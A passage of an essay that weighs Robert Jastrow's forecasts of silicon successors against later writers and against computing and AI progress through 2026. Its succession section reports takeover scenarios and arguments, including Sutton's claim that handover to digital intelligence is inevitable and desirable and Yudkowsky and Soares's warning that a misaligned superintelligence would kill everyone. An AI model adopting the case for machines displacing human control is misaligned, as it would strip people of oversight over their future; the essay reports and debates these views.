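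Moravec more or less conceded Roszak's complaint about dualism. He assumed that mind is entirely the result of interacting matter. Yet he wrote that if a mind can move from one machine to another, it has an identity apart from its machinery, and that this has "clear dualistic implications". He did not want to do without a body, though, and the patients in his scenario get a new one in the style and colour they choose.

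### Heirs, runaway and merger

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) brought these ideas to a wider audience. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, does not mention Jastrow. Moravec did not need to draw on him, since his own essay of the 1970s already contained the main ideas. Jastrow compared the successors to mammals replacing the dinosaurs, while Moravec called them our "artificial progeny".

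Moravec also found a more practical use for evolution, proposing that engineers repeat it by starting with robots about as capable as simple animals and adding a few abilities at a time. Robots would first learn from success and trouble, as animals do by conditioning. Later, perhaps by 2020, they would have an internal simulator of the world, so that a robot could learn to avoid a staircase by imagining the fall. By about 2030 they could acquire human-like reasoning from the rest of the AI industry. Gould's objection about breeding largely does not apply to this proposal, because designs pass from one machine to the next through human culture, and eventually through machines that design their own offspring.

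Moravec saw mind transfer as a way for people to keep up with superior machines. He thought long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to those machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. But in his account, people who transfer do not stay themselves for long. They edit their own programs, swap memories with others and eventually remember mostly what happened to other people. The scientist to whom Jastrow promised eternal life might therefore soon cease to exist as a distinct person.

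Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made self-improvement central to his forecast. In a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected runaway self-improvement to follow and called this the Singularity, a point beyond which the old ways of predicting the future stop working. Jastrow had given his new species a million years to evolve, whereas Vinge expected developments that people had put "a million years" away to happen within the next century.

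Vernor Vinge took the idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence from I. J. Good, but complained that Good had not followed it through. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Human extinction was one possibility, and he did not think it was necessarily the worst. He did not expect governments to prevent any of this, because each advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever makes it first. He acknowledged that if single neurons do far more computing than most people suppose, hardware could stall well short of the brain's computing power, and nothing would ever "wake up".

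Vinge also had a doubt about immortality. He thought that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, be more like a repeating tape loop than a person, but that growth might leave a mind with little fellow feeling for its original self.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is the closest of the three to Jastrow in structure. It sets the growth of computing inside a history of the universe, with a timeline that runs from the big bang to 2099. Kurzweil wrote that there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers by 2099, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he put the Singularity in 2045. He may not have taken anything from Jastrow, since anyone extrapolating the same curve might write a similar book. Kurzweil held that we know from evolution that another technology will take over when silicon chips reach their limits. Gould's criticism of Jastrow,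 that a biological past is no sure guide to a technological future, applies equally to this claim.

Kurzweil predicts that people will have their brains scanned and move into better hardware, so humans will merge with machines rather than be replaced by them. The philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's book in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He accepted all its predictions about computing power for the sake of argument, but denied that they mattered to consciousness. In his view, a computer simulation of a brain is not conscious, just as a perfect simulation of a stomach cannot digest a pizza. The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* quotes another reviewer, Diane Proudfoot, who wrote in Science that Kurzweil's blunders in history and philosophy inspired "little confidence in his imaginings about the future".

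Searle's pizza example is good but perhaps too convenient. Digestion has to produce chemicals, and a simulation of it produces none, but a simulation of someone doing arithmetic produces real answers. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like digestion or more like arithmetic. Searle had no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of materials other than neurons, provided that it duplicated the brain's power to cause consciousness and did not merely run a program.

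Searle's objection counts much more against Jastrow's claim that a scientist could live on in a computer than against his prediction of silicon successors. If Searle is right, the scientist would die and leave behind a machine that convincingly imitates him. But a computer with no inner life could still outdo people at everything and take over.

### Whether succession would be good

Jastrow, who told Penthouse that computers would triumph, spent little time on whether people should want them to. Some AI researchers now debate that question openly. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans is "inevitable". His reasons were that humanity has no single authority that could decide otherwise, that researchers will eventually work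 out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

This argument is stronger than Jastrow's because it doesn't require a trend in the fossil record. Its last premise is the doubtful one. Bacteria, Gould's example, still occupy much of the planet without any intelligence, although large animals that compete with humans have mostly lost. Sutton then described a sequence from dust to stars, planets, life and finally designed beings, and said that people should be proud of bringing about the last stage. This again treats history as a ladder, now extended to the whole universe. He acknowledged that people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring or as strangers.

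Daniel Faggella, who writes and organises events on the subject, welcomes succession only under certain conditions. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He counts consciousness among the things that would make it worthy, so for him, whether a handover would be a triumph or a catastrophe depends on the answer to Searle's question.

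Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think that nobody is in a position to choose a worthy successor. Jastrow assumed that engineers could program useful drives into a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers train modern AI systems without understanding what is inside them, and argue that a superintelligence made this way would pursue goals no one intended and kill everyone in the process.

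The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind current AI, signed it. The signatories did not need to agree on whether a machine could ever deserve to succeed us, but they wanted the public to have a say in the matter. Sutton's first premise is that no one can give the public that say.

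## How the forecast compares with what happened, 1981 to 2026

### Computing power

Jastrow's growth rates were too low. When he wrote his magazine pieces, the leading supercomputer was the Cray-1 of 1976, which could do at most 160 million arithmetic operations a second. The leader today is LineShine, in Shenzhen, which kept first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2026 with 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10^18 operations a second), according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine is about 14 billion times as fast as the Cray-1, which works out to a tenfold increase every 4.9 years over fifty years. Jastrow's rates would have given a factor of 1.8 million (tenfold every eight years) or 14 million (tenfold every seven) over the same period.

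Jastrow's rates did fit the period he took them from. Moravec reports in *Power and Presence* (1998) that computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, which is tenfold every 6.6 years. The doubling time then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to about a year in the late 1990s. These figures are for computing power per dollar, so they don't match the supercomputer record exactly, but they suggest that Jastrow measured the trend well and went wrong by assuming it would hold steady.

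Part of the extra growth came from building bigger machines. The Cray-1 drew 115 kilowatts, and LineShine draws about 42.2 megawatts (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026), roughly 370 times as much. Supercomputers' performance per watt has improved about 37 million times, or tenfold every 6.6 years, which is very close to the rate Jastrow gave Penthouse. This may be the fairer test, because he predicted compactness as well as computing power.

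The fastest machines are also improving more slowly. IBM's Roadrunner passed a petaflop (10^15 operations a second) in May 2008, as Time reported, and Japan's Fugaku reached 442 petaflops in November 2020. Between those dates the record grew tenfold about every 4.7 years. From Fugaku to LineShine the record grew fivefold in five and a half years, or about tenfold every eight years, which is the rate in Jastrow's Time essay.

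But the money has gone into the big cloud companies' systems. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if those companies entered theirs. The Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the amount of AI computing added each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. The total already installed equals more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, the standard unit for such counts.

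### The devices Jastrow was counting on

Jastrow expected bubble memories and Josephson junctions to drive progress in computing through the 1980s, but neither did. Companies spent an estimated $1 billion on bubble memory research, according to the Computer History Museum's *Innovative Ideas & Stepping Stones Part I*. A few bubble memory products were used in video games and machine-tool controllers before hard disks and silicon memory chips made bubble memory obsolete.

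Work on the Josephson junction lasted longer and cost more. *Between research and development* (Mody 2016) traces its history at IBM. The device consists of two superconductors separated by a very thin insulator, and it can switch in far less than a billionth of a second. The US National Security Agency paid about a quarter of the cost of IBM's project from late 1972, hoping for a computer fast enough to break Soviet codes. In 1980 an internal study estimated that a Josephson chip might one day run three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. Twelve of the fifteen members of a task force voted to cancel the project, but IBM gave a new manager two years to show that the technology could work. The device still tended not to reset between steps, and fixing this would have made it much slower. IBM cancelled the project on 23 September 1983, and a Japanese government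 project that ran until 1989 reached the same conclusion.

Silicon had simply improved too fast for it. Someone at IBM sent the study's leader a cartoon of a man trapped in a bottle labelled "Josephson" while another man points at him in glee, though both are inside a larger bottle labelled "silicon". For a prophet of silicon life this was a lucky mistake, since IBM made its junctions out of metals such as lead and niobium. (They did find a use later, in quantum computers. The experiments that won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics measured tunnelling across a Josephson junction, as Chemistry World's *2025 Physics Nobel Prize winners* (2025) explains.)

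Jastrow was wrong about the components and underestimated the growth in computing power. Total computing power can keep growing even if one type of device fails, as long as engineers have others to choose from.

### When computers matched the brain

The crossover date depends on how much computing a brain does. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) calculated that a typical computer was a million times less powerful than a human brain. At Jastrow's rates, computers would take 42 to 48 years to become a million times more powerful, which puts the crossover between 2020 and 2026.

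Moravec's own numbers imply a wider gap, though. By his figures, the computer performed a million simple steps a second and the brain had 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, a ratio of 40 million. He also compared the two in bits per second and got 40 trillion for the brain against 10 million for a PDP-10, a ratio of 4 million, which he described as "about a million".

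Moravec's third method was the visual-cortex estimate from his 1976 essay, but with two minutes allowed for each computer operation instead of 160 seconds. He mistakenly converted the cortex's 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. With the correct figure, vision alone needs 1.2 million times the computer's power. Moravec took the visual cortex to be a tenth of the brain, so the whole brain needs about 12 million times the computer's power.

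Twenty years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take 1,000 MIPS, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. A PDP-10 ran at roughly 1 MIPS, so his estimate of the gap between that computer and the brain had grown a hundredfold.

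The most thorough later estimate is probably Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. His estimate based on the brain's known mechanisms, such as the signals that pass between neurons, ranged from 10^13 to 10^17.

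| Estimate | Brain's lead over a 1 MIPS computer of 1978 | Crossover at Jastrow's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1978, headline figure | 1 million | 2020–2026 |
| Same article, bits per second | 4 million | 2024–2031 |
| Same article, vision (corrected) | 12 million | 2028–2035 |
| Same article, neurons switching | 40 million | 2031–2039 |
| Moravec 1998 | 100 million | 2034–2042 |
| Carlsmith 2020, central figure | 1 billion | 2041–2050 |

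The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure the computing power needed for different tasks. Moravec's 1998 figure allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was assuming an efficient program that reproduces, by any method, what a group of a thousand neurons does together. Estimates based on signals at the synapses, the connections between neurons, are higher. There are roughly 100 trillion synapses, so even one signal a second at each makes 10^14 events a second, and each event may take several operations to model. If the chemistry inside the cell also matters, the estimate rises much further. Nobody knows how much of this detail thinking requires.

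Real computers improved faster than Jastrow expected, so they matched the brain sooner than the table shows. Moravec estimated in 1978 that 10,000 of the best supercomputers of the day would equal one brain, and by about 1998 a single supercomputer was 10,000 times as fast as the Cray-1. By that estimate, Jastrow was right to put the crossover in the 1990s, because he underestimated both how far computers lagged behind the brain and how fast they would improve, and the two errors cancelled out. By Carlsmith's central estimate, Roadrunner matched the brain in 2008, but it needed nearly 20,000 processor chips and was hardly compact. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about as many operations per second on one chip, though at lower precision. If compactness counts, the crossover came closer to 2022 than to the 1990s. Computers still haven't matched the brain in energy use, since an H100 draws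 up to 700 watts and a brain about 20.

### What the computers could do

In 2000, no computer was working like the freshly minted Ph.D. Jastrow had predicted. One reason is that AI researchers hardly benefited from the growth in computing power between 1960 and 1990. In the mid-1960s they used $10 million supercomputers. According to Moravec, their budgets then shrank about as fast as computing became cheaper, and by the late 1980s they were working on $10,000 workstations. Their programs ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) in both 1960 and 1990, a speed he called "barely insect power". By 1997 they ran at over 100 MIPS, and computers were reading print, recognising speech and steering cars across the country.

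Chess was the exception, because the game's prestige attracted large companies and special hardware. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It is the best example from the 1990s of what Jastrow had in mind because it was very strong and very narrow, though it was much narrower than any Ph.D.

Jastrow may have set his date too early because he overestimated the computers of 1978. In the Time essay, he credited the best of them with following an argument, writing "pleasing poetry and music", and conversing so convincingly that people did not know they were talking to a machine. Some programs of the time did briefly fool people with stock replies. The passage is a fair description of an ordinary chatbot today, though few people would now call its conversation "somewhat distracted".

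By late 2026, AI's strength is no longer in doubt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct after running it through several independent checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, often finish software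 jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

"Very narrow", however, is wrong. The same general-purpose models write software, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject, so they have more breadth than any Ph.D., but their abilities are uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and small changes to the question, the average fell to 86%. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so models fail more often on it than in ordinary use. Still, 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception. Moravec had written in 1978 that computers are worst at what comes most naturally to people, and he put seeing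 first.

### Whether circuits were enough

Jastrow believed that a machine with enough circuits, densely enough connected, would match the brain. The record since 2012 supports him more than many of his contemporaries would have expected. Artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, were an old idea that worked poorly until researchers could run large ones on fast chips. Since then, bigger networks trained with more computing have kept gaining abilities that nobody programmed into them. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued more generally that methods that simply use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject.

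A machine's ability depends on its training data as well as its number of circuits. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) compared two language models trained with about the same amount of computing. Gopher had 280 billion adjustable connections and was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Chinchilla had only 70 billion connections but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on nearly every test.

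Methods matter as well. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. No amount of 1990s hardware would have helped much without the internet's text to train on and a good way to learn from it. Moravec anticipated some of this. He noted in 1998 that the human genome holds a few billion bits, far too few to specify the wiring of 100 billion neurons, so most of that wiring must come from experience. He also pointed out that machines have an advantage over animals because one machine can learn something slowly and pass it to every other machine as a copy.

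Jastrow mentioned learning by experience, but he treated it as something the computers of 1978 already had, although it was most of what remained to be invented.

### Partnership and succession

On partnership, Jastrow's picture of machines with great reasoning power working beside human managers is close to how the leading AI companies operate. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. (In an interview published a month later, the lab's chief nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.)

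The human contribution varies a great deal, even in mathematics. Alpöge guided Claude for months to get his proof, whereas OpenAI got most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), who summarizes reporting by Quanta Magazine in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. If working from a single prompt becomes normal, the managers will have less to do than Jastrow thought. People also still decide which machines to build and pay for the electricity. Jastrow told Penthouse that silicon entities would run "the complex affairs of our twenty-first-century society", but people still run those affairs, and silicon entities advise many of those people.

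Humans remain in charge of the Earth, and computers do not maintain or reproduce themselves. Jastrow allowed a million years for the new species to evolve fully, so it would be unfair to call his prediction a failure, but a forecast that allows so much time can't be counted as a success either. He also expected computers to emerge as a form of life in about 1993, but biologists still did not consider them alive after that date. Today's AI models meet his loose tests of reacting, reasoning and learning far better than any computer he had seen, but most people still don't regard them as alive.

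Forecasters disagree about how soon machines will match people in general ability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considered a harder milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record at prediction) said 2047. The different milestones explain some of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs.

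Neither milestone is succession in Jastrow's sense, because machines could match every professional and still work for people, or take over while still being bad at some jobs.

### Copying minds and hearing from other stars

Mind transfer has advanced the least of Jastrow's predictions. Copying a brain requires first mapping its wiring, and researchers have so far completed such maps only for very small animals. In 2025 Berg and colleagues released a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or half a million times as many. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium, a group of American laboratories, published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that sample.

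Simulations have advanced more in size than in fidelity. In November 2025 Kuriyama and colleagues ran a model of a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, at roughly a thirtieth of real-time speed. A human brain has about ten thousand times as many neurons. More importantly, they built the model from general data about cell types and their typical connections, so it does not contain any particular mouse's memories. Shiu and colleagues (2024) came closer to copying an individual brain when they simulated the mapped wiring of an adult fly's brain. Their model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when the fly tastes sugar, but it used very simple neurons and did not learn.

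The method is a bigger obstacle for Jastrow's bold scientist than the numbers. The MICrONS team first recorded the activity of neurons in a living mouse, then cut the brain tissue into more than 25,000 slices to photograph it. Current techniques would kill the scientist, with no guarantee that his mind would be in the computer. In 1978, Moravec imagined a surgeon who read the neurons without damaging them, using "neutron tomography" and "ultrasonic radar". No instrument can yet do this for a whole brain at the level of single synapses.

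Jastrow expected replies from other civilisations between about 1993 and 1998, but none came. This is weaker evidence against him than it sounds, because a reply takes as long to return as the signal took to arrive. Regular television broadcasts began around the 1940s, so only replies from within about 30 light-years could have reached us by 1998, and the limit is still little more than 40. Only a tiny fraction of the galaxy's stars are that close.
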